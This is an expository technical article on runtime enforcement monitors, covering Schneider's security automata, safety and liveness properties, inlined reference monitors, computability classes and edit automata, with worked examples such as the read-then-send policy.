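# Runtime enforcement monitors: from security automata to SMT-checked traces and LLM agents

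## Execution traces, safety properties and monitors that intervene

A runtime enforcement monitor observes a program as it runs and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. Familiar examples are firewalls and the parts of an operating system that check each attempt to open a file. The subject lies between computer security, which supplied the first such mechanisms, and formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish what programs can and cannot do. Its main theoretical problem is which rules a monitor can guarantee using only the steps the program has taken so far.

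### Events, traces and policies

An event is one observable step of the monitored system, together with its data. It may be a system call (a program's request to the operating system) or something coarser, such as an outgoing message with its recipient. A trace is the ordered sequence of events from one run, and a prefix is the part of the trace up to some point. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts on outside systems, such as a mailbox or a file store, through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments. For a monitor placed around an agent, each tool call is an event.

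A policy states which behaviour is allowed. *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, gives the example of a policy that lets a program read a secret file but forbids it to send messages afterwards. Schneider had in mind downloaded code, which might otherwise read a user's files and pass on the contents. If *read* stands for reading the file, *send* for sending a message and *work* for any other step, then the trace "send, read, work" obeys the policy, while "read, work, send" breaks it at the third event.

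Even this policy keeps messages from leaving after a read only if every way of sending a message is labeled a *send*. Schneider warns that some of those ways may lie deep inside the system, where somebody has to find them.

A policy can concern the whole set of traces that a program can produce. A property is a policy that can be checked on each trace separately, so it defines a set of allowed traces. Formally, a policy P is a property if there is a test p on single traces such that P holds for a set of traces Σ exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Σ.

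Read-then-send is a property, but the absence of leaks it is meant to ensure is not, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done in other runs. Suppose a program reads the file and then sends the word "yes". If it would have sent "yes" whatever the file contained, the recipient learns nothing about the file. If it sends "yes" only when the file contains a certain name, the recipient learns that the name is there. The trace is the same in both cases, and a monitor never observes the other runs that would distinguish them. Schneider concludes that no monitor of the kind he studies can enforce exactly the absence of information flow, though a monitor can enforce a stricter property that implies it. Read-then-send is such a rule, and it keeps the secret from being sent in a message but also forbids many harmless messages.

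### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

The standard division of properties into safety and liveness goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which deals with programs whose processes run concurrently. In Lamport's original wording, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. According to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), the two categories grew out of Robert Floyd's 1967 methods for proving that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it eventually stops. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed more general versions of both properties.

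Rigorous definitions followed later. Lamport supplied one for safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the one for liveness. They model a run as an infinite sequence and let a run that terminates repeat its final state for ever. In the terms used here:

- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite prefix α such that αβ violates P for every continuation β.
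- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P.

The α in the first definition is a bad prefix, meaning that every continuation of it violates the property. For read-then-send, "read, work, send" is a bad prefix because the program cannot undo the send, but "read, work" is not, because the program may still finish without sending anything.

"Whenever the program reads the file, it eventually closes it" is a liveness property. However long the file has stayed open, the next event could be the close, so no finite prefix can show that the program has violated the property. A monitor therefore has no moment at which it can detect a violation, as it would with a safety property. In principle, a deadline removes this difficulty. Schneider points out that "nobody is denied the resource for ever" is not a safety property, whereas "nobody waits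 longer than a fixed maximum" is one, because any prefix containing an overlong wait already violates it.

Many requirements mix the two kinds. Take "the program never sends after reading, and it eventually closes the file after every read". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property, however tangled, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology (safety properties are the closed sets of a suitable space, liveness properties the dense ones), but the construction also goes through in plain terms:

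1. Given a property P, let S be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P. S contains P, and S is a safety property, since any trace outside it has a bad prefix.
2. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. A trace that belongs to both S and L must then be in P, so P is the intersection of S and L.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite prefix. If some continuation of it lies in P, that continuation lies in L as well. If none does, the prefix is bad, every continuation falls outside S, and so every continuation is in L.

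In the mixed example, S is "no send after a read", and L consists of the traces that meet the whole requirement and those that violate S. A monitor that can only stop the program can enforce S but not L. This is roughly the limit that Schneider's security automata made exact in 2000.

Alpern and Schneider also show that, in any system with at least two states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, so not every way of splitting a property is useful. Even "no send after a read" can be split into two properties, neither of which has a bad prefix. Someone who writes a policy as a list of separate requirements can therefore hide an enforceable rule in requirements that no monitor could check individually.

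### Writing properties in temporal logic

Formulas make such rules precise enough for a machine. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977, the year of Lamport's paper. A temporal formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and four operators cover most of what policies need:

| In words | In symbols | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | G φ, or □φ | φ holds at i and at every later position |
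| eventually φ | F φ, or ◇φ | φ holds at i or at some later position |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some position j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j |
| once φ (in the past) | O φ | φ holds at i or at some earlier position |

With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", read-then-send becomes G(send → ¬O read), which means that whenever the present event is a send, no read has ever occurred. The formula G(read → G ¬send) is equivalent but refers to future events instead of past ones. The first version suits a monitor better because it refers only to events up to the moment when the monitor must decide. The closing rule is G(read → F close).

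Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example of an operator that yields a property combining safety and liveness. The formula ¬send U approve requires that no message be sent before an approval arrives, which is safety, and that an approval eventually arrives, which is liveness. All these definitions assume an infinite trace. Real runs end, so monitors built from temporal logic need a further convention for handling an "eventually" that has not been satisfied by the end of the run.

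### Proving, reporting and intervening

The most thorough way to make a program respect a property is to prove, before the program runs, that none of its possible traces violates the property. Lamport's 1977 method does this for safety properties with an invariant, a statement about the program's state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For read-then-send, an analyst would have to show that no path through the code leads from a read to a send. Schneider notes that when such a proof succeeds, no run-time mechanism is needed. In proof-carrying code, one scheme he describes, the supplier ships a proof with the program, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before starting the program.

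*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) gives the usual reason for checking programs at run time, which is that the number of states to examine explodes as systems grow. A monitor avoids this by analysing only the current execution. Cassar distinguishes three kinds of monitoring by what the monitor does with the result. In *runtime verification*, the monitor passively receives events and flags a violation or a success without affecting the program. In *runtime enforcement*, the monitor wraps around the program and counters a wrong step before it takes effect, either by suppressing the program's events or by inserting events on its behalf. *Runtime adaptation* falls between the two, since the violation may happen and the monitor then tries to limit the damage.

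In the file example, a verification monitor would record that the program sent a message after reading the file. An enforcement monitor would sit between the program and the network and block the message. The difference matters a great deal for secrets, because nobody can undo a leak, and perhaps less for mistakes that an administrator can reverse later.

The techniques can be combined. Cassar recommends breaking a large requirement into parts, enforcing the parts that a monitor can handle, and proving the rest in advance.

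### The reference monitor

The engineering conditions for an enforcement monitor are older than the theory. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that users with different security clearances had to share, and it concentrated on the malicious user: someone with legitimate access who writes programs to subvert the machine from inside. Its findings appeared as Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The central proposal is the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of the references authorised for that user. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, traces the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. Three requirements come with it:

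- The mechanism must be tamper proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper proof and small enough to analyse and test completely.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

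Anderson applies these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always in force. The operating system could itself be counted as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It also did not reliably resist tampering, since a number of penetration exercises against GCOS III had already succeeded.

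Anderson's monitor compares each reference with a table of rights. In the read-then-send example, the program has the right to read the file and the right to send messages, but a fixed table can't represent the order in which it uses them. The monitor must either remember something about the prefix or withdraw the right to send once the read has occurred. Schneider's lecture slides, *Science of Security*, present the reference monitor more broadly, as a mechanism that gets control at every event relevant to the policy and blocks execution if the event would violate the policy. The slides list "Don't send msg after reading file F" as an enforceable policy.

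Later work treats the first two requirements as assumptions behind its theorems. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) lists situations in which a monitor that is correct in theory fails in practice, such as when a program accesses a hardware device directly, so that the monitor cannot intercept it, or corrupts the monitor's code or data. The paper's theorems, like Schneider's, hold only if an engineer has ruled out such situations. None of the theorems includes the third requirement, though meeting it would let the engineer be confident that the first two are met.

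### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues treat a monitor as a transformer of traces. The program attempts a trace σ, and the outside world observes a possibly different trace M(σ). In their account, a monitor must be sound and transparent to enforce a property correctly. *Soundness* requires that M(σ) obey the property for every σ. *Transparency* requires that if σ already obeys the property, M(σ) equal σ or at least be equivalent to it in the system at hand, as when closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once.

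A monitor must be both sound and transparent to be useful. A monitor that suppresses every event is sound for any property, provided the empty trace is allowed. Ligatti and colleagues assume it is, because a program that has not started has broken no rule. A monitor that blocks only messages is sound for read-then-send, but it also removes the send from the allowed trace "send, read, work". A monitor that passes every event unchanged is transparent, but it lets the forbidden trace "read, work, send" through.

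A monitor with one bit of memory meets both conditions for the read-then-send policy. The bit starts at 0, and a read sets it to 1. When the program attempts a send, the monitor allows it if the bit is 0 and stops the program if the bit is 1. The monitor is sound because no send can follow a read in the output, and transparent because it never stops a program whose trace obeys the policy.

The two conditions place few limits on how a monitor handles a run that violates the policy. Given "read, work, send, work", the one-bit monitor stops the program, and the output is "read, work". A variant that drops the message and lets the program carry on outputs "read, work, work", and it is equally sound and transparent. But the program then continues as if its message had been sent, and neither definition covers how that may affect the rest of the run.

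## 1972 to 2006: Schneider's security automata and the limits of stopping a program

Anderson's 1972 study described how to build a reference monitor but left open which policies even a flawless one could enforce. In 1989 John Rushby argued informally that a security kernel can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. In 2000 Schneider replaced this argument with a proof about a class of mechanisms called EM, for execution monitoring.

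A mechanism belongs to EM if it observes the steps of a running program and terminates the program when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and the one-bit monitor for read-then-send are all in this class. It excludes tools that alter a program before it starts, as well as compilers, which analyse the program's text and so use information about runs that may never happen.

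### Three conditions on an enforceable policy

Suppose a mechanism in EM enforces a policy P. It must decide when to terminate the program by applying some test p to the trace so far. Schneider derives three conditions that P and p have to meet:

1. *The policy judges each trace alone.* A set of traces Σ satisfies P exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Σ. The monitor observes one run, so nothing about other runs can enter its decision.
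2. *A rejected prefix stays rejected.* If p(τ) is false for a finite trace τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The program might halt right after τ, and the monitor cannot foresee whether it will. It must therefore prevent τ from occurring at all, which rules out every continuation of τ as well.
3. *Rejection comes after finitely many events.* If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite prefix of σ. A monitor that has let every finite prefix through has let the whole run through.

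These conditions imply that the policy is a safety property. Let σ be any trace that violates the policy. By condition 3, σ has a finite prefix α that fails the test, and by condition 2, every continuation of α fails too, so α is a bad prefix. Condition 1 makes the policy a property, and a property whose every violation has a bad prefix is a safety property. Mechanisms in EM can therefore enforce only safety properties, but they cannot enforce all of them.

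The lecture slides *Execution Monitoring*, from Aarhus University, teach the proof using small programs that read and write on a secret channel and a public one. One policy forbids public output after secret input. This is the read-then-send policy applied to these channels, and it meets all three conditions. Another policy requires the program to copy every public output to the secret channel. A trace that ends just after a public output violates this policy because the copy is missing, but the next event can be that copy, so a rejected trace can become acceptable when extended. The slides also list the policy that public output does not depend on secret input, which fails condition 1 because it is a rule about information flow.

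Schneider uses an argument about subsets to show why a policy that judges traces one at a time cannot express the absence of information flow. If every trace in a set satisfies such a policy, so does every trace in any subset. Removing traces therefore cannot violate the policy, but it can create an information flow. Suppose a program holds a secret bit x and publishes a bit y, and all four combinations of values can occur. An observer who sees y learns nothing about x. If we remove the two traces in which x and y differ, y always equals x and the observer learns the secret, even though the original program contained both remaining traces. Monitors work by removing traces, so one that stops the program when the secret is 1 and lets it finish when the secret is 0 reveals the secret to anyone who can see whether the program finished.

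Guaranteed service requires that a customer who pays eventually receives the service. It is a liveness property and fails condition 3. By condition 2, the test has to accept "pay", "pay, work" and so on, since the provider could still serve the customer after each one. If the provider takes the money and works on other things forever, it violates the requirement even though every finite prefix passes the test. Schneider's enforceable substitute forbids the provider from doing anything after a payment except serving the customer, so a provider that takes the money and stops executing also complies.

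A deadline makes such a requirement enforceable by termination only if the policy allows runs that end early. Schneider counts "nobody waits for the resource longer than a fixed number of execution steps" as enforceable, because the monitor can terminate the program before the limit passes. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) argue that a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a requirement to release each resource within ten steps of acquiring it. They judge a terminated run as it stands, so a program stopped at step nine violates the policy because it has not released the resource.

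Several monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a designer can split a long enforceable policy into short ones and give each its own monitor. A designer can also enforce a stricter policy than the intended one, such as a ban on sending after reading in place of a ban on leaks. Bauer and colleagues call this conservative enforcement, which guarantees soundness but gives up transparency.

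### The security automaton

Automata theory supplies a notation for these properties. A *security automaton*, as Schneider defines it, has four parts:

- a countable set Q of states, which may be infinite;
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states;
- a countable set I of input symbols, which represent the events;
- a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives, for each state and event, the set of states that may come next.

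A security automaton keeps track of the set Q′ of states it could currently be in, starting with Q₀. On reading an event s, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. It rejects the trace if Q′ becomes empty and otherwise accepts it, whether the trace is finite or infinite. Unlike textbook finite automata, it has no final states to mark acceptance. Every policy written this way is a safety property, because Q′ can only become empty at a particular event and no later event can refill it.

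Read-then-send needs two states, *n* (no file read so far) and *r* (file read), with *n* as the only initial state. A read leads from *n* to *r*, and every other event leaves *n* unchanged. From *r*, a send leads nowhere, so δ(r, send) = ∅, and every other event leaves *r* unchanged. The trace "send, read, work, send" then runs as follows:

| Event | Q′ before | Q′ after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
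| send | {n} | {n} | the program sends |
| read | {n} | {r} | the program reads |
| work | {r} | {r} | the program works |
| send | {r} | ∅ | the monitor terminates the program |

To enforce a policy, a monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Each step the program is about to take becomes an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol, the program performs the step; otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. The output is always the longest prefix of the attempted trace that the automaton accepts.

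Diagrams of larger policies would be unreadable, so Schneider also describes states by variables and transitions by rules that update them. One example encodes an access-control scheme by Lampson, with variables for the current users, the current objects and users' rights over those objects. A user may operate on an object only with the matching right, and only a user with control over an object may grant or withdraw other users' rights to it. The rights are part of the automaton's state, so they can change during the run.

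### Compiling the automaton into the program

A monitor's overhead depends on how it intercepts events. If every change in the program's state counted as an event, the monitor would have to act at every machine instruction. Monitoring system calls adds less overhead, because the hardware already passes control to the operating system at each one, and the automaton can run there. Schneider notes that the monitor can also skip any event that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. Memory-protection hardware can filter events this way, but a program that corrupts the filter defeats the monitor.

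Another option is to put the automaton inside the program. Software-based fault isolation, a technique from 1993, edits a program's object code so that the program never attempts an illegal memory reference. In 1999 Úlfar Erlingsson and Schneider extended the idea from memory references to arbitrary security automata. Their prototypes, named SASI, handled object code for Intel's x86 processors and for the Java virtual machine. The method has three steps:

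1. A tool adds variables to the program that hold the automaton's current state. Only the code that the tool inserts can access them.
2. Before each instruction that produces an event, the tool inserts a copy of the automaton. The copy updates the state, or halts the program if the automaton has no transition.
3. The tool simplifies each copy to fit its place in the program, removing tests and updates that cannot matter there.

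For read-then-send, the state variable is a single bit. The copy before each read simplifies to an instruction that sets the variable to 1, and the copy before each send becomes "if the variable is 1, halt". The copies before additions and jumps disappear. The edited program contains its own monitor, which the literature calls an *inlined reference monitor*.

Inlining falls outside EM because it modifies the program before the program runs, but it can enforce every policy that an EM mechanism can. Instead of trusting a separate monitor, users must trust the tool that inserts the checks. If the tool misses one instruction that sends messages, or if the program can jump past an inserted check, the theorem about the automaton no longer applies to the edited program.

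### Control over the program

Schneider's method takes for granted that the monitor can stop further events, and for some safety properties it cannot. One of these is the limit on waiting for a resource, if the policy states it in seconds and not in execution steps. An automaton for it needs an event for each tick of the clock. When the limit approaches, the monitor can terminate the program but not the clock, so the next tick arrives and completes the bad prefix. (Later theories separate the actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe.)

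The model also assumes unlimited memory, since an automaton may have infinitely many states, more than any computer can represent. Schneider's example is a policy that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, which requires the monitor to store a number that can grow without limit. Schneider expected real security policies to need only modest storage because existing mechanisms managed with little.

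Schneider also considers a milder response than termination, in which the monitor notifies the program and lets it choose a different step. Permitting this response would not enlarge the class of enforceable policies, and requiring it would shrink the class, because some safety properties have prefixes that no further event can extend without a violation. For example, if a policy limits how many execution steps a program may wait for a resource, and the limit has been reached with nobody able to grant the resource in time, the only way to comply is to end the run.

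### Safety properties that no program can check

The three conditions do not limit how hard the test p may be to compute. In his 2000 doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Foundations for the run-time analysis of software systems*, Mahesh Viswanathan added the requirement that a computer be able to decide p for every finite trace.

Kim, Kannan and colleagues (2002), in *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring*, give a safety property that fails this test. Each trace consists of a program x written in zeros and ones, a marker, an input y, and then the letter b repeated forever. The trace is allowed if x halts on y. If x never halts on y, the trace has a bad prefix as soon as the first b arrives, because x and y are then complete. To recognise that prefix, the monitor would have to establish that x never halts on y, and Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem shows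 that no program can do this for every x and y.

Kim and colleagues therefore call a property monitorable if it is a safety property and its set of bad prefixes is *recursively enumerable*, meaning that some program eventually confirms that any bad prefix is bad, though it may run forever on a good one. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* later proposed a definition of a monitor broad enough to cover every safety property, and concluded that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily complex. So whether safety and monitorability coincide depends on whether the definition of a monitor limits computation.

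Even when a property is monitorable, a monitor may take a long time to detect a violation. If the example is reversed, so that the trace is allowed only if x does *not* halt on y, a monitor can run x on y in the background, one step for each b, and report a violation when x halts. It will eventually detect every violation, but perhaps a million events after the first b made the violation certain. That delay may be acceptable for a log that an administrator reads later, but not for an enforcement monitor if the harm occurs during those million events.

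### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with mechanisms outside EM. It models a program as a Turing machine that writes its events on a separate tape. The first event encodes the program's text, so a monitor has the same access to the text as an analyser that works before the run. Differences between the classes therefore come from what each mechanism can compute and do, not from missing information.

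| Mechanism | A policy belongs to the class if | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | an algorithm decides in finite time, for every program, whether the program satisfies it | the program terminates within 100 steps | the program never writes to the boot sector |
| Monitoring, as an upper bound | an algorithm rejects every violating program in finite time and runs for ever on the others | the program never writes to the boot sector | the program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |
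| Program rewriting | a computable function turns every program into one that satisfies it, and turns a program that already does into an equivalent one | the program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | the program halts on at least one input |
| Monitoring, corrected | it meets both the monitoring bound and the rewriting condition | the program never writes to the boot sector | the program never terminates, if termination is the monitor's only intervention |

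An analyser can check the 100-step limit by simulating the program on every input of 100 symbols, because the program can read at most that many in 100 steps. Deciding whether a program will *ever* write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer, is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor avoids this problem by waiting until the program is about to write there.

The upper bound for monitoring is the class of *co-recursively enumerable* policies, those for which an algorithm can eventually reject every violating program and no others. Viswanathan had proved that this class matches Schneider's three conditions plus computability. Given a computable test p, the algorithm lists every finite prefix that the program can produce and applies p to each, so it eventually finds a failing prefix if the program violates the policy. Conversely, given an algorithm that rejects every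 violating program, we can define p to reject a prefix of n events if the algorithm rejects the program within n steps. This p is computable, but when it rejects may have nothing to do with what the program is doing at the time.

Without the computability requirement, the class would include a liveness property. The first event reveals the program's text, so a test that did not have to be computable could use that event to reject every program that does not always halt. Hamlen and colleagues use this example to show that the three conditions alone define too large a class.

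Program rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. In the secret-file policy, an untrusted program can list a directory that contains a file whose existence is secret. The policy requires the program to behave exactly as it would if the file were absent, so checking it means comparing each run with a hypothetical one. A monitor cannot do this by running both versions side by side, because equivalent runs need not match step for step, and the monitor might wait forever for one of them. A rewriter can enforce the policy by editing the program so that every directory listing omits the file. This edit prevents the program from reacting to the file and changes nothing if the program would have ignored it, so the rewriter does not need to determine which it would have done.

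The policy "the program halts on at least one input" defeats rewriters, if two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs. Hamlen and colleagues prove this by turning a supposed rewriter R into a solution of an unsolvable problem:

1. Take any program M. Build M′, which receives a number i and an input σ, runs M on σ for i steps, halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops for ever.
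2. R(M′) must halt on some input, since everything R produces satisfies the policy. Search until such an input appears, consisting of a number j and an input σ′.
3. Run M on σ′ for j steps. If M halts, M satisfies the policy.
4. If M does not halt in that time, M′ loops on an input on which R(M′) halts, so R has changed the behaviour of M′. R may do that only to programs that violate the policy, so M′ halts on no input, and neither does M.

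This procedure would decide, for every M, whether M halts on at least one input, and no algorithm can do that. So R cannot exist.

How much rewriting adds depends on which programs count as equivalent. If a computer could always decide whether two programs are equivalent, static analysis could enforce every policy on single traces that a rewriter can, by rewriting the program and checking whether the result is equivalent to the original. Hamlen and colleagues point out that practical rewriting tools, including SASI, rely on complicated notions of equivalence that their designers mostly left unstated. Without those definitions, we can't say exactly which policies the tools enforce.

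Hamlen and colleagues found policies within the monitoring bound that rewriting cannot enforce, even though rewriting can inline a monitor. They argued that monitors cannot really enforce those policies either, sometimes because the intervention itself violates the policy. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a policy that forbids termination, although that policy meets every condition in the definition.

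Other exceptions concern timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program signals *release* when it has finished, and the service may then lend the resource to another program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after releasing it. One test rejects the program at the release if any continuation could still use the resource. This would prevent two programs from holding the resource at once, but it is undecidable. Another test rejects the program only when it uses the resource after a release. This is trivial to compute, but by then another program may also hold the resource. Both tests accept and reject exactly the same programs, so the original definition does not distinguish between them.

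The corrected class treats the monitor as part of the system, so the program and the monitor's interventions together must obey the policy. Hamlen and colleagues call a test *benevolent* if a decision procedure can reject every bad prefix of a violating program, perhaps early, without ever rejecting a program that satisfies the policy. They prove that when a policy lies in both the monitoring and the rewriting class, under a notion of equivalence suited to inlined monitors, a test is benevolent if it induces the policy, respects that equivalence and rejects every extension of a prefix it rejects. This guarantee protects only programs that satisfy the policy on every input. If a program violates the policy on some input, the procedure may also stop it on inputs where it would have obeyed the policy, which the transparency condition of Ligatti and colleagues would not permit.

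### Monitors with a limited memory of the past

A monitor may also have to work with an incomplete record of the run. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) limits what the monitor can store but not its computing power. A *shallow-history automaton* stores only the set H of events it has allowed so far, not their order or how often each occurred. When it allows an event a, its state becomes H ∪ {a}, and its decision on the next event may depend only on that event and the set.

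Read-then-send is in this class because the monitor only has to check whether the set contains a read. To show that some safety properties are outside it, Fong uses a policy over four events that allows only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. The monitor's state is the same set, {a, b}, after ab and after ba. To allow c after ab and d after ba, it has to allow both events in both cases, so it also accepts the forbidden sequences abdc and bacd.

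A monitor can enforce several policies used in practice by remembering only a set of past events. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open those of a competing bank, so the monitor only needs to remember which files the consultant has opened. In one-out-of-k authorization, the monitor sorts programs into types by what they do. For example, a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. A set is also enough for some rules about order, such as a fixed sequence of procedures for processing a document, provided that no procedure can occur twice. If procedures may repeat, the monitor must also be able to delete events from its set.

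Fong generalises this to any rule α for summarising the past, provided that two histories with the same summary still have the same summary after the same further event (α(w) = α(w′) implies α(wa) = α(w′a)). Each such rule defines a class of enforceable policies, and a summary that distinguishes more histories lets a monitor enforce at least as many policies. A monitor with the complete history can enforce every non-empty set of finite traces that contains all prefixes of its members. A monitor with no memory can only forbid fixed events, so it can enforce "never send" but not "never send after a read".

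For some pairs of summaries, neither is more powerful than the other. The Java virtual machine uses *stack inspection*, which bases permissions on the procedure calls in progress. It can forbid b while a is running, but it cannot forbid b for good once a has run, because the stack keeps no record of a after it returns. If a procedure reads the secret file and returns, a stack-based monitor can no longer enforce the read-then-send policy. A shallow-history monitor can, but it cannot forbid b only while a is running, because after a has returned once, its set of past events doesn't show whether a second call to a is in progress.

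These comparisons hold only for a fixed choice of events. If each event includes its position in the run, the set of past events determines their order, and a shallow-history monitor can enforce every policy that a security automaton can enforce on the original events.

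## 2002 to 2013: monitors that suppress, insert or cannot stop actions

Schneider's theorem limits monitors to safety properties because it assumes they can respond only by terminating the program. Bauer and colleagues mention that by 2002 two practical tools, one by Erlingsson and Schneider and another by Evans and Twyman, could run arbitrary code when a program was about to break a rule, but nobody had analysed which policies such tools enforce. Bauer and colleagues proposed treating a monitor as an editor that reads the program's stream of events and outputs a possibly different one. In theory, such a monitor can enforce some liveness properties. Ten years later, a second group studied monitors that observe some events but cannot prevent them.

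### Four kinds of monitor

In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues distinguish four models by what the monitor may do when the program attempts an event:

- A *truncation automaton* accepts the event or halts the program. This is Schneider's security automaton, recast so that it outputs a trace.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop the event and let the program continue.
- An *insertion automaton* can accept the event or halt the program, and before doing either it can output events of its own. It cannot drop an event and continue.
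- An *edit automaton* can do all of these things.

A later definition needs only two moves. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, described an edit automaton as a triple (Q, q₀, δ). Q is a finite or countably infinite set of states, q₀ is the initial state, and δ is a computable function from Q × A to Q × (A ∪ {·}), where A is the set of events and the dot stands for "no output". Suppose the automaton is in state q, the program's next event is a, and σ is whatever the program will attempt after that:

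- *Insertion.* If δ(q, a) = (q′, b), the automaton outputs b and moves to q′, while a keeps waiting. The pair (q, aσ) becomes (q′, aσ).
- *Suppression.* If δ(q, a) = (q′, ·), the automaton outputs nothing, moves to q′ and discards a. The pair (q, aσ) becomes (q′, σ).

To accept an event, the automaton inserts a copy of it and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses every event from then on. Because the set of states Q may be infinite, a state can record every event the automaton has suppressed so far, and the main theorem about edit automata depends on this.

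### Precise enforcement

Ligatti and colleagues say a monitor *precisely* enforces a property if its output always obeys the property and if, whenever the program's trace σ is allowed, the monitor outputs each event of σ before considering the next. They prove that if the program may attempt any sequence of events, all four models precisely enforce the same class, the safety properties, so the extra powers do not let a monitor precisely enforce more properties.

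Suppose a finite trace τ violates the property. If the program attempts τ and stops, the monitor must have output something other than τ. If some continuation τρ were allowed, then on that run the monitor would have to output exactly τ by the time it had read τ. But it has read the same events at that point in both runs, so it cannot do both. Hence τ has no allowed continuation, which makes it a bad prefix.

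This argument relies on the monitor not knowing whether more events will come. Bauer and colleagues consider a tool that edits the program beforehand so that every run ends with a special *stop* event, which a timeout supplies if the program stops producing events. They show that an insertion automaton can then enforce the ten-step limit on holding a resource, which a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot do. The automaton counts the steps and inserts the release itself if the limit or the stop event comes before the program releases the resource.

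Advance knowledge of the program also leads to differences in what the other models can enforce. Suppose every program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it, and an administrator now wants to allow only one use. A truncation automaton would have to halt a program at its second use, leaving the resource unreleased. A suppression automaton drops the second use and accepts the release. An insertion automaton can respond to the second use by inserting the release and halting. Because this technique works in general, insertion automata can precisely enforce every policy that suppression automata can, and some that they cannot. However, they may alter the run far more, as in this example, where the insertion automaton ends the program while the suppression automaton removes only one event.

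### Effective enforcement

*Effective* enforcement requires only soundness and transparency. The monitor need not run in lockstep with the program, so it may delay events. Ligatti and colleagues use the monitor's freedom to output an equivalent trace to show that suppression and insertion differ in what they can enforce.

Their example for suppression is a rule that users must log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone, but two authenticated logins have a different effect from one. If the first event is an unauthenticated login, the monitor cannot accept it, because the run may end there. It cannot halt either, because an authenticated login may follow and make the trace allowed. It also cannot insert an authenticated login, because the user may then log in with authentication, making two. A suppression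 automaton drops the unauthenticated login and waits.

They illustrate insertion with the San Francisco cable car. A passenger may board once and must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. Showing it twice is allowed. If the passenger boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton adds "show ticket to driver" to the trace. A suppression automaton cannot handle this case well, because accepting the boarding risks a violation and suppressing it changes a trip that may turn out to be allowed.

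Neither insertion automata nor suppression automata can enforce the policy in a third example. In a small market, take(n) means taking n apples and pay(n) means paying for them. Whoever takes apples must pay for them, either before or after taking them. When pay(n) arrives, an insertion automaton cannot accept it, since the customer may never take the apples, and cannot insert take(n), since the customer may be about to take them anyway. When take(n) arrives, a suppression automaton cannot accept it, since payment may never follow, and cannot drop it, since that would alter a valid trace if payment comes next. An edit automaton can hold the event back and output it once the transaction is complete.

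### Take and pay, event by event

In the 2003 report's general method, the monitor adds each incoming event to a buffer and checks whether everything the program has attempted so far forms an allowed trace. If it does, the monitor outputs the whole buffer and empties it. Otherwise it outputs nothing.

To apply the recipe to the market, we need to specify some details of the policy. A customer who takes apples must pay for them in the next event. A customer who pays first may browse before taking the apples. Customers may always browse outside a transaction.

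| Event attempted | Trace so far allowed? | Buffer afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| browse | yes | empty | browse |
| pay(1) | no | pay(1) | nothing |
| browse | no | pay(1), browse | nothing |
| take(1) | yes | empty | pay(1), browse, take(1) |
| take(2) | no | take(2) | nothing |
| pay(2) | yes | empty | take(2), pay(2) |
| take(3) | no | take(3) | nothing |
| browse | no | take(3), browse | nothing |
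| pay(3) | no | take(3), browse, pay(3) | nothing |

The customer obeys the policy up to the sixth event, and the output to that point equals the attempted trace. At the eighth event, the customer browses instead of paying for the three apples. The trace now has a bad prefix, so the buffer never empties again and the customer's later events never take effect. The final output is the longest allowed prefix of the attempted trace.

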